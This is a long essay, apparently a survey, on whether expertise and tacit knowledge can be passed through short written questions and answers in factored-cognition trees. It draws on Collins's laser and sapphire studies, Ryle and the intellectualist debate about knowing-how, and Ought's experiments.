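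Training a model on the tree's answers would not obviously help. In Christiano's scheme, the model sees thousands of cases, but it learns to give the beginners' answers.

Consulting an expert should work better, provided the expert has the full situation and not just a summary of it. A chess position can be written on one line, so a grandmaster who receives it in a message has everything she would have at the board. An executive is more like the baker who cannot press the dough, because she relies on gossip, hearsay and conversations with customers that a written question may leave out. Yet Dreyfus advised a good executive to ask trusted experts what they would do and what they see as important. He evidently thought that people who each have their own stock of cases could learn something useful from each other's words.

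The letter-sorting experiment shows how a tree might also use its workers' everyday expertise. If one worker can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, the others may find it easy. But to do this, she has to see that a rule about vowels and a rule about stamps have the same form, and most people who struggle with the cards would not think of the envelopes.

Chess is the most encouraging case for rebuilding expertise without an expert, but also the least representative. A worker can pass on the whole position after each possible move, and the workers together can look further ahead than a grandmaster does. The Dreyfuses' argument against rebuilding expertise applies to problems where the workers must first decide what to look at. For example, if the worker at the top leaves out the heavy load in the car when she divides up the question, nobody below her will know to ask about it.

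## Collins: three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks people get confused about tacit knowledge because they treat it as one thing. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates three kinds and considers whether each could be put into words. Some knowledge goes unsaid because nobody happened to mention it, some because human bodies can't make use of the words, and some because it belongs to a community.

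Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that his first paper was about how physicists learned to build a laser, and that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him his topic was tacit knowledge. He is more interested in how knowledge spreads between people than in what it feels like to use it. His account therefore starts from what a message can convey, which makes it easier to apply to a question tree than Polanyi's or Dreyfus's.

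### Strings

Collins calls the message a string, meaning any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on a page or sound waves in the air. He avoided "symbol" because a symbol already means something, and he later said that "thing" might have been a better choice than "string". A page of Hungarian is the same string whoever holds it, but it conveys knowledge only to a reader who can interpret it.

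When a string fails, a longer one may work. Collins calls this elaboration. A visitor puzzled by "Sat" on a bus timetable will probably understand "Saturday", and if she doesn't, "the day after Friday" may be enough. Elaboration works when the reader lacks a fact but knows the words needed to understand it, so no amount of it will help someone who reads no English.

Collins also counts three other ways of making something explicit. People can change a string's physical form so that it works better, as a printer does by enlarging small type. They can build a machine that does the task, or they can explain scientifically how the task gets done. On this broad definition, a skill can be explicable even if no expert could describe it and no learner could use a description of it.

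### Relational knowledge: what people could say but don't

Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid for no deep reason. People could put it into words, at least a bit at a time, but something about their circumstances or their relations with one another gets in the way. Collins gives several reasons:

- The expert may be keeping a secret, as when a baker won't tell a rival what goes into her rye loaf.
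- She may need to point. A learner who sees and touches the dough may grasp at once what neither words nor a photograph could tell him.
- There may be too much to list. A storekeeper may know where thousands of spare parts are without anyone having had time to write it all down.
- She may misjudge what the learner lacks, which Collins calls mismatched salience. A difficult task has endless details that might matter. She mentions the ones she thinks he needs, and he doesn't know what else to ask.
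- She may not know that she knows it. She does something important out of habit, and the learner copies the habit without either of them noticing.

Amidon (2022), in *Troubling the Tacit*, gives an example that resembles the last of these. He filmed firefighters searching a building during a training exercise. They stopped several times, for 5 to 30 seconds, but remembered moving continually and could not explain the pauses when they watched the film without sound. After Amidon added the sound, he saw that they had stopped whenever their commander spoke on the radio. They then told him that they couldn't hear the radio while working. They could explain the habit, but only after a recording had shown it to them.

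### The laser

The laser study shows several of these obstacles. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories copied the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a gas laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory he calls Origin. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressures to get more power, but electricity passing through dense gas tends to form a single arc instead of spreading out evenly. Origin solved this by sending pulses across the laser that were too short for an arc to develop. It had a working device in early 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970.

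The machine was inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at the five North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. Every successful laboratory had visited or telephoned one that had a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Often they went home after a visit, failed, and had to visit or phone again. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that nobody succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

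Secrecy was part of the reason. Laboratories told Collins that anyone could come and look round, but some only answered the questions visitors asked. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth", and the visitors didn't know enough to ask for the rest.

Misjudgement also hindered the transfer of knowledge. One source laboratory gave out equations for the curved surfaces of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that talking to other laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

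Some of the most useful knowledge passed without anyone noticing. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that had to connect to the laser's top electrode. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The inductance of such a long lead, which slows changes in the current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would copy the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and the lead would be short enough.

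The philosopher Tim Thornton doubts that this last case is knowledge at all. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), he argues that because nobody in the early days knew that the length of the lead mattered, the short leads seem to have resulted from copying, not from anything the builders knew. Whether or not it is knowledge, a question tree would have trouble with it, because no expert could have mentioned the lead in reply to a question. A worker comparing photographs of working and non-working lasers, however, might have spotted the difference.

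The study is weaker evidence against learning from writing than it first appears. The early articles were meant mainly to establish priority, and a member of Origin told Collins that such articles never contain enough to let others repeat the work. The builders were therefore learning from texts whose authors had deliberately left things out. Some of them were also helped by telephone calls, which carry only words. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory had begun working from it when Collins wrote, and its first step was to phone the authors to check the tolerances. Collins said he could not rule out that somebody might one day build the laser from published sources.

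### The sapphire

Deliberate omission played a smaller part in a later case involving sapphire, which rings for a very long time once set vibrating. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, Q, which is higher when the ringing fades more slowly. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second, the ringing falls to half its size in about 0.22 × Q / f seconds.

For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values up to 400 million at room temperature. With a Q that high, a small test crystal vibrating about 40,000 times a second would take about 37 minutes for its ringing to fall by half. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because they would add less noise, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the Russian measurements. None of them got above about 50 million until the summer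 of 1999, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

The experimenter hangs a crystal a few centimetres long in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, so nearly every mistake makes the Q look too low.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group eventually succeeded. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as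 good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a week of about 90 hours' work, the team measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what they learned from Checkhov could have been written in an email. He used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. He did exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the time it took to pump out the chamber. A diagram in the Russians' book had shown a short thread, but readers could easily have assumed it was not drawn to scale. This is another case of mismatched salience, since the Russians had no reason to think the length needed a comment.

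Other parts were harder to write down. The book mentioned that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and suggested pork fat, but no one had words for the right amount. Checkhov would sometimes run a fine silk thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. One of them could see from the band of grease on a crystal that there was slightly too little.

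The group also learned patience. Before Checkhov came, they were tempted to believe a reading if they got it several times in a morning, whereas he would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins thought scientists could convey much of this in writing if they began reporting how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes now, such as 165 runs over 17 months at first and about seven runs per sample later. Readers could then judge how long to keep trying.

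Trust was also important. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, although they had seen no high measurements there, and they kept believing them through months of failure. The group's leader said it was clear from working alongside Checkhov that "the guy was just superb". A worker in a question tree gets her answers from strangers and has no such reason to persist. Personal contact may not have been indispensable, however, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire.

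### Somatic knowledge: what the body can't use as instructions

Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins thinks that cyclists can't use Polanyi's formula for balance because a bicycle falls too fast for them to calculate what to do. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon. If gravity were weak enough for a bicycle to topple slowly, the rider might have time to follow the formula, and a robot with quick enough reactions might follow it on Earth.

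He says the same about typing. Skilled typists slow down if they pay attention to the keys, but a machine could scan a clear page and type it as fast as any of them. The typists' difficulty comes from how humans work, so it isn't evidence about whether anyone could describe the task.

Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, applies this to a patient with a rash that depends on her temperature and on antibodies in her blood. She can't tell her doctor exactly when it started, because she can't feel her antibody levels and her memory is imperfect. A machine that continuously measured the rash, her temperature and her antibodies could record how the rash changes, and the doctor might find an equation that predicts it.

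In his reply to his reviewers, Collins says that people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, as they could relational knowledge, although Amidon takes him to mean that nobody can. Collins means that science could describe the process, but a learner would still need practice to acquire the skill. Describing a particular skill may also take a long time and require measurements that nobody has made.

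Thornton objects that Collins is describing tasks rather than what anybody knows about them. A typist's knowledge of where the keys are does not become less tacit because somebody builds a typing machine. This seems a fair objection to a theory of knowledge, but the task is what matters for a question tree, since workers may be able to rebuild a method without the expert's help.

### Collective knowledge: what only a community can teach

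Collective tacit knowledge concerns how to behave appropriately in a society. Collins thinks the Dreyfuses overlooked it when they described the stages of learning to drive. Changing gear is much the same in every country, but traffic conventions differ. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, whereas drivers in some other countries do it to warn people that they are coming through. Drivers also have to know when they can edge into a junction and when doing so will seem rude.

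A visitor can look up the meaning of a flash, but such conventions depend on context and keep changing, and somebody has to judge which departures from them are acceptable. In his 1974 paper Collins used the letter *x* in algebra to show why a list of rules doesn't help. The letter means the same in chalk as in print, and on a Monday as on a Tuesday. A capital *X* may mean the same or something different. In two unrelated equations *x* may stand for different numbers, though people are using it in the same way. The list would grow into one of every use anyone has ever made of *x*, and it still wouldn't cover the next one. Collins thought it made sense to say that a teacher taught him to solve equations in the third week of January, but not that someone taught him to use symbols in a particular week.

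Collins thinks that people get this kind of knowledge only by living among those who have it. They hear how others talk, see what others accept, and get corrected. He thinks the knowledge belongs to the society, and according to Taber (2013), who reviewed the book, he sees individuals as parasites that feed on it. If someone moves away, that person's knowledge will gradually go out of date.

Most skilled activities involve all three kinds. Collins points out that a martial artist could win a bout with a baseball bat, but other martial artists would not count using one as a proper move. Similarly, a bread machine can knead, but people still have to judge what counts as an acceptable loaf.

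Collins says only that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some genius may one day explain how societies work. The argument from traffic and algebra, like the Dreyfuses' argument about the gear rule, counts mainly against a list that has to cover every case in advance.

### Fluency without practice

Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one. He could not have built a detector, but he learned to discuss their work as they did. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. He thought that people acquire it by talking with specialists over a long period, and that reading the literature is not enough.

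He and his colleagues, including Robert Evans, tested it with the Imitation Game, a version of the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to, and tries to work out which is which. In one set of experiments, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges could not reliably pick them out. People without perfect pitch pretended to have it and did much worse. This fits Collins's theory, because colour-blind people have spent their lives in conversation with people who see colours, whereas few of us spend much time among people with perfect pitch.

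Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a physicist from the same field answered in writing. One question was whether a detector with two arms could pick up a wave that, in an imaginary theory, makes a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing shape. One contestant answered that it depended on the direction of the source. The other answered that the detector could if you added the changes in the two arms, instead of subtracting one from the other as usual. Nine researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers. Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006 that seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

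The test involved only one man and seven questions, which called more for understanding the physics than for long calculation. It still shows that someone who has never done the work can give written answers that specialists accept as a specialist's. A tree could therefore get an expert's opinion from people who have only talked with practitioners for years. Those people would be little help if the tree had to produce a working device, as the builders who relied on a middle man discovered. Collins gained his fluency in conversation, so the test does not show that a stranger could gain it from written messages.

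### Objections to the three-way division

Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, think that relational knowledge is not on a par with the other two kinds and that Collins misnamed it. In their view, the body and the community are places where knowledge might be located, while secrecy and oversights are just reasons why it hasn't reached someone. They also want anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit to say for whom and when. A secret recipe may be written in the baker's notebook and still be tacit for her rival. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, likewise thinks the line between tacit and explicit becomes ambiguous in the case of relational knowledge.

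More important for factored cognition, Soler and Zwart find no place in Collins's scheme for tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual. For example, the algebra student's suspicion that she should look for the smallest step in a subgroup comes from weeks of private work, and it isn't a secret, a bodily skill or a social convention. Collins could reply that it is relational and that she just hasn't been asked about it, but she may be unable to say what prompted it. His three kinds therefore don't clearly cover the case that Stuhlmüller expected to be hardest.

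Stephen Turner objects to the collective kind. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that Collins confuses the logical conditions for people to understand one another with a fact about groups. Turner thinks social interaction can explain the same abilities without shared knowledge. On either view, a newcomer has to spend time with people who know the conventions, so the dispute makes little practical difference to a worker with fifteen minutes.

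It can also be hard to tell whether knowledge has been passed on. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension between Collins's work on tacit knowledge and his earlier idea of the experimenters' regress. When scientists disagree about whether an effect exists, they can't tell who did the experiment properly without knowing the right result, and they can't know the right result without a properly done experiment. This problem never arose with the laser, because everyone could see whether it worked. If nobody can check the answer to a question, the people running a tree might not be able to tell whether its workers lacked some tacit knowledge.

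### Language models

Collins, who has long written about artificial intelligence, accepted in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024) that language models had improved startlingly and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. But he held that this is not the same as growing up in a society. Children first learn from the people around them what is true and what is right, whereas developers try to correct a model after it has learned from enormous amounts of text. He thought this explained why ChatGPT stated made-up claims as fluently as facts. He allowed that future systems might acquire something equivalent to a childhood if they became good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects.

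Collins's objection is about how models learn, so it doesn't settle what they can do. If judges in an Imitation Game could not tell a model's answers from a specialist's, he would have to say either that the model had interactional expertise or that passing the test is not enough to show it.

### What a written question could carry

| Kind | What stops people saying it | Could a written question carry it, on Collins's account? |
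|---|---|---|
| Relational | Secrecy, the need to point, too much to list, a wrong guess about what the learner lacks, or not noticing that one knows it | Usually, a bit at a time, if the expert is willing and someone thinks to ask. Some answers need a sample or a demonstration |
| Somatic | The speed and limits of the human body and brain | The expert probably can't answer, but scientists could in principle describe the process. Reading the description would not give anyone the skill |
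| Collective | It belongs to a community, depends on context and keeps changing | Not to an outsider. A member of the community can still answer a question that relies on it |

Workers don't need to send one another the collective tacit knowledge they all already have, although this kind looks like the most serious obstacle to factored cognition. In the sapphire case, Collins found that no collective tacit knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the "language of science". Ought's workers also share a great deal, so one can ask another whether a customer would find a letter rude without either having to define rudeness.

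So the difficulty is with knowledge that specialist communities have and the workers lack. Physicists know whose measurements to believe, and mathematicians know which steps of a proof they can leave out. Bakers in one town know how dark a crust their customers will accept. In a tree of only generalists, no worker has this knowledge, and on Collins's view none could acquire it in fifteen minutes from a message of any length.

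The tree could still get some of this knowledge indirectly. Workers with a bakery's records could learn from the loaves customers returned how dark a crust was too dark, without anyone explaining the local taste. Their rule would be right until the taste changed, and they would need new records to notice the change. Designers could also add specialists, but then they could no longer assume that all workers share the same background. A baker and an accountant would need an intermediary who could talk to both, and Collins's experience suggests that becoming that fluent takes years.

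## The view that know-how is knowledge of an answer

Polanyi, the Dreyfuses and Collins all give reasons why an expert's written answer may leave something out. Philosophers who write about know-how have mostly argued about what happens when it leaves nothing out. Suppose a woman who has never swum asks in writing how to do the front crawl. She receives a complete description of the stroke, including how to hold her body, when to turn her head and when to breathe out. The description is true, she believes all of it, and she is fit enough to swim this way. Polanyi would doubt that anyone could write such a description, since swimmers rely on clues they cannot list. Even if someone did, she would probably swim badly on her first attempt.

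Philosophers disagree about what she still lacks. Some think she has learned truths about swimming, and that know-how does not consist of truths. Others think knowing how to swim is knowing the answer to the question "How could I swim?", and that she has not yet grasped the answer in the right way. The second view sounds promising for factored cognition, because workers in a question tree exchange only questions and answers.

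### Ryle's well-informed fool

Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering truths or rules and then acting on them. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player can recite them all from memory, but he still plays badly. He doesn't notice when a maxim applies, or he can't see how to apply it. Ryle's clever player finishes his list without helping the other player, whereas the Dreyfuses' driving instructor never gets to the end of his list of exceptions.

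Ryle's main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule for what they are doing, and consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it well or badly. For example, they may pick a rule that doesn't fit the case.
3. By step 1, they consider the rule intelligently only if they have already considered another rule, about how to choose and use rules.
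4. The same is true of considering that other rule, and so on without end.
5. So nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People obviously do, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle compared this to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can get started by borrowing some.

Ryle took a similar puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding more such truths won't help, because he lacks the ability to infer one truth from others. A worker in a question tree who could not reason would be stuck in the same way, however many answers her helpers sent.

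Ryle thought that even plain facts take some skill to possess. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but be unable to work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford when told its distance from Henley. Ryle said that such a person has the fact as a museum has an exhibit, not as a workshop has a tool.

The regress is a good argument against the idea that people must consult a rule before every intelligent act, but a weaker argument that know-how is not knowledge of truths. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room uses her knowledge that the door opens by turning the knob and pushing, without stopping to consider it. Carlotta Pavese's survey of the debate, *Knowledge How* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes attempts to repair the argument by claiming that using knowledge of a truth always takes some separate know-how.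 If so, using know-how would seem to take further know-how too, and Ryle's own theory would face the same regress.

A later version of the argument starts from the fact that people can use what they know intelligently or stupidly, even without deliberating. This is close to the chess example, which seems to me the part of Ryle's case most relevant to written instructions.

Ryle accepted that people can extract principles from what good cooks, anglers and reasoners do, and can in principle always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He called such principles "banisters for toddlers", because they help people who are still learning. But he held that "we can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." On his view, the woman with the description has an excellent manual but still needs to practise while someone corrects her. He thought the same of mathematics, philosophy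 and scientific method, so his claim also covers the intellectual work that Ought hoped to split up.

### Knowing a way to do it

Intellectualism is the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of truths. Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) revived it with an argument from grammar. If Mary knows where her piano is, she knows the answer to "Where is her piano?" If she knows what to do in an emergency, she knows the answer to "What should she do in an emergency?" It would be odd if "Mary knows how to play the piano" worked differently, so it should also mean that she knows the answer to a question.

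In this case the question is "How could she herself play the piano?" The full theory is that a person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it, *w*, and she knows that *w* is a way for her to do it. She need not know every way, so someone who knows only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta.

Critics object that this view relies too much on English. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no question word. Russian has a verb for know-how, *umetj*, that never takes a question. In one sentence, a Russian speaker can even use the ordinary verb for knowing to say that John knows how to play the piano, and *umetj* to say that he doesn't. Pavese suggests that the first half means that John knows how one plays the piano, and the second that he doesn't know how to play it himself. Intellectualists can accept both claims.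 Someone who reads the description of swimming certainly learns how one swims.

Another argument for intellectualism doesn't depend on grammar. Katherine Hawley gives the example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie absent-mindedly taps the packet whenever she smokes, and the tapping annoys him. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, but she doesn't seem to know how to, because she is wrong about what annoys him. Know-how therefore seems to need more than the ability to get a result. Many philosophers think it enables people to get the result intentionally. Someone who cuts the right wire by luck, for example, has not intentionally defused the bomb. Some add that getting a result intentionally requires knowing the means.

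### The practical mode of presentation

The simple version of intellectualism wrongly implies that the woman with the description knows how to swim, because she knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim.

Stanley and Williamson answer that she must also think of that way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, and it can affect what a person does even when the facts stay the same. For example, a man who sees in a shop window's reflection that somebody's coat is caught in a door won't tug at his own coat until he realises that he is the man in the reflection. Similarly, a swimmer and a reader of the description may know the same fact about the crawl, but the swimmer thinks of it in a way that guides her arms and legs.

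Several critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure. John Koethe suspected that it assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. If a person can think of the crawl in this practical way only once she can swim, the theory has added her ability under another name. For any truth about swimming, it seems that someone could know it and still not know how to swim. Ephraim Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that such modes cannot adequately solve this problem.

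Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, considered another solution, based on two meanings of "could". "You could swim like this" may mean that you could do so now, or that you could after some training. The description is true of an untrained reader only in the second sense, but to know how to swim, she needs to know a way that she could swim now. If Stanley is right, no message could give her the know-how before she had trained, because the fact she needs to know would not yet be true.

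In Glick's counterexample, a skilled swimmer called Mary loses her memory and forgets how she swims, although her body is as capable as before. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that she can swim this way now. She learns a truth about her present abilities, but Glick thinks she would still drown if she fell into a pool. The example is less clear than the case of the beginner because it works only if we accept that Mary could keep her ability while having no way of using it.

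Pavese defends practical modes of presentation by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. On her account, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it through instructions she can carry out, down to the smallest parts. This is less mysterious than the original idea, but it makes ability part of the definition. The reader of the description may be able to turn her head and to kick, but she probably can't yet breathe out under water while rolling her shoulders, so her instructions include steps she can't execute.

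After brain surgery, a patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of facts or events, but he improved over ten trials at tracing a star while looking at it only in a mirror. Opponents of intellectualism concluded that skill and factual knowledge depend on different systems in the brain. Intellectualists reply that he had to be told again what the task was before he could do each trial. Both sides can accept that H.M. relied on instructions to know what to do and improved through practice.

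### Answering while acting

In *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* (2019), Joshua Habgood-Coote agrees with Stanley and Williamson that know-how concerns the answers to a question, and with Ryle that it is an ability. On his account, a person knows how to do something if, in most relevant situations, she can come to know, while doing it, a detailed answer to the question of how to do it there.

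In mathematics, a person working on a hard problem often doesn't know how to solve it until she has nearly finished. She may split it up or try several techniques first. In simpler cases she already has the answer. To know how to open a safe, she needs to know the code and be able to apply it to the dial.

Habgood-Coote does not count someone who has only read a book on skiing as knowing how to ski, because the reader can answer questions about skiing but can't produce the answers while going down a slope. The woman with the description is in the same position. She can say when to breathe, but if a wave covers her face as she turns her head, she has to find out, while swimming, what to do.

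Stanley and Williamson moved some way towards this idea in *Skill* (2017), where they proposed that a skill is a disposition to know. This helps explain how skilled people cope with new situations. Habgood-Coote thinks it is better to identify know-how with the ability than with the knowledge it produces.

Habgood-Coote's theory gets its practical character from a broad notion of an answer. He treats answering as a state of mind that need not involve speech. A climber may know how to get up a difficult wall but be unable to explain it without the holds in front of her. Skilled cricketers give wrong answers when asked how they catch a ball, but Habgood-Coote holds that they answer correctly while catching it. Such answers may last only a moment and never be put into words, so a question tree could not pass them on.

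The theory gives more reason for optimism about what a tree could do as a whole. Habgood-Coote considers a good general engineer who has never fixed a dishwasher but could work out how. On his view, whether she knows how to fix one depends on how much time the situation allows. In *Collective practical Knowledge is a Fragmented Interrogative capacity* (2022), he extends this view to groups, and thinks a good account should explain how a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do. If workers could jointly find the right answers in time, the tree might have know-how that nobody in it had.

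### Can you learn how by being told?

Telling people things is usually an easy way to give them knowledge. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who believes him, John knows it too. But if Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John still can't swim. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, uses this contrast to object to intellectualism. People can tell each other where or when something is happening as easily as they can share facts, so if know-how were also knowledge of an answer, it should be as easy to pass on.

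Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, points out that we learn a lot from talking to people in ways other than simply accepting what they say as true. For example, a coach may tell a swimmer that her legs are sinking. The remark helps because she can try again and feel the difference, which she could not do if she read it at home.

Peet argues in *Testimonial Knowledge-How* (2019) that people sometimes gain know-how just by accepting what a speaker says. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) argues more broadly that facts and know-how can each be easy or hard to pass on. Opening a safe is an easy case, since anyone who can turn a dial needs only the code.

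Yuri Cath's light bulb example shows that a book can also convey how to do something. Charlie knows almost nothing about light fittings, but he reads accurate instructions for changing a bulb and understands them perfectly. By chance, he has opened the book to its only reliable page. Its disgruntled author filled the rest with misleading advice. Philosophers disagree about whether Charlie's luck stops him from knowing how to change a bulb, but he can follow the instructions either way.

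Intellectualists can also reply to Poston that telling doesn't pass on every kind of factual knowledge. A witness to a murder and a juror who hears the testimony may both know who did it, but the juror has not gained the witness's way of knowing it. Pavese thinks know-how is similar. Mark can tell John truths about swimming, but this doesn't give John the practical way of thinking about them.

If this reply works, it saves intellectualism but removes the reason it seemed promising for factored cognition. Even if know-how is knowledge of an answer, a reader may understand and believe a correct written answer and still not know how. Stanley himself wrote that some ways of thinking "cannot be acquired by mere description". But Ryle's theory, if true, would not show that writing can't give people new abilities, since Charlie can now change a bulb.

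Charlie does better than the woman with the description because he can already do everything his instructions mention, such as gripping and turning. Pavese's comparison with programs explains this well, even for someone who rejects the rest of her theory. A written answer is enough when it breaks the task into steps that the reader can already carry out and combine, as in the multiplication example.

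The algebra exercise is harder to classify. If someone tells the fifteen-minute worker the student's idea about the smallest step, she can probably finish the proof, and she then knows how to prove that theorem. But the next exercise may need a different idea, and she has not learned from the message how to find it.

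## The case for and against rebuilding expertise from small written steps

The advocates of factored cognition do not need the fifteen-minute worker to learn how to find the idea for the next exercise. They need a tree of such workers to find it between them. Christiano and Stuhlmüller gave reasons in several places for thinking that a tree might do this, and together their reasons make an argument with four premises:

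1. A question tree can carry out any procedure that a computer can.
2. Experts got their skills through a finite process, from evidence that a tree could also have.
3. The tree's enormous cost hardly matters, because a trained model will later imitate it cheaply.
4. The workers are ordinary competent people, who can judge small steps and look for better ways to split a problem.

### Running a procedure and finding one

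In late 2018 Ought had a working demonstration of the first premise. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, used the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x stands for a function that returns whatever it receives, and λx.λy.x for one that receives two things and returns the first. In principle, any program can be written this way. Elkins set up a question-answering version of the CEK machine, a standard method for evaluating such expressions that keeps track of the part being evaluated, what each variable stands for, and what remains to be done. He asked the system for the value of (λx.x)(λy.y), which is λy.y, and of (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which is λw.w. The software stored each human action and reused it whenever the same situation came up. After those two examples it could evaluate every other expression without human help, including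 some that raise numbers to powers and some that loop forever.

Two examples were probably enough because the method has only a few kinds of step. But Elkins already knew the method, so he showed that people who each see a fragment can carry out a procedure that somebody else has worked out. Similarly, a 1950s computer could in principle have run a modern chess program, given enough memory and time, but nobody then knew how to write one.

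The second premise gives some reason to think that the right procedure exists. The baker became good by handling dough and seeing how the loaves turned out. If her brain did nothing a computer could not do, some procedure leads from that experience to judgements like hers. Polanyi would reject this, since he thought no explicit procedure could fully replace tacit knowledge. Even if he was wrong, the tree may not have the same evidence, because the baker learned partly from the feel of the dough, which the bakery's records may not describe.

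Even if the procedure exists, the workers have to find it. Stuhlmüller's answer was that they can use the tree to search for it. The worker at the top first asks what approach to take to the problem, then asks someone to apply the approach that comes back. With a larger budget for the first question, the approach may change completely, and workers can also ask how best to search for approaches. Before anyone reads the bakery's records, one group could study how people find rules in data.

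In a later comment on his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which showed how to split particular questions, such as roughly how large some quantity is. To solve problems far beyond what they could manage alone, the workers would have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seemed to him harder to get right.

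### Why the cost might not matter

Some methods are easy to state but too slow to use on large problems. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports that the total is at least ten. To find the chance of a double, one worker can list all 36 outcomes and others can cross out those with a lower total. Two of the six remaining outcomes are doubles, so the chance is one in three. The same method would work for a medical diagnosis, but thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a billion combinations. Stuhlmüller was happy with methods like this as long as each step was correct, since nobody would have to carry them out in full.

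Repeating Christiano's training scheme saves work because each round adds another level to the tree that the model imitates. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that if each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers, though he thought the approximation would probably be poor.

Stuhlmüller warned that automating even 90 per cent of the steps would not be enough for a tree that large. The model has to replace whole branches at once. He said in 2018 that this would take much better machine learning than anyone then had, and that some subjects would almost certainly resist it. The finished model also has to be fast. Christiano thought an approach that made a system even ten times slower than its less careful competitors would almost certainly fail. So the premise about resources applies only to the imaginary tree.

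A reader of the talk asked why anyone would split up a question that a person can answer if the model learns only the final answer. A few experts thinking in the normal way would produce the same training data with much less work. This seems right wherever good experts are available, so splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones is mainly worth the extra work when no available person can answer it well.

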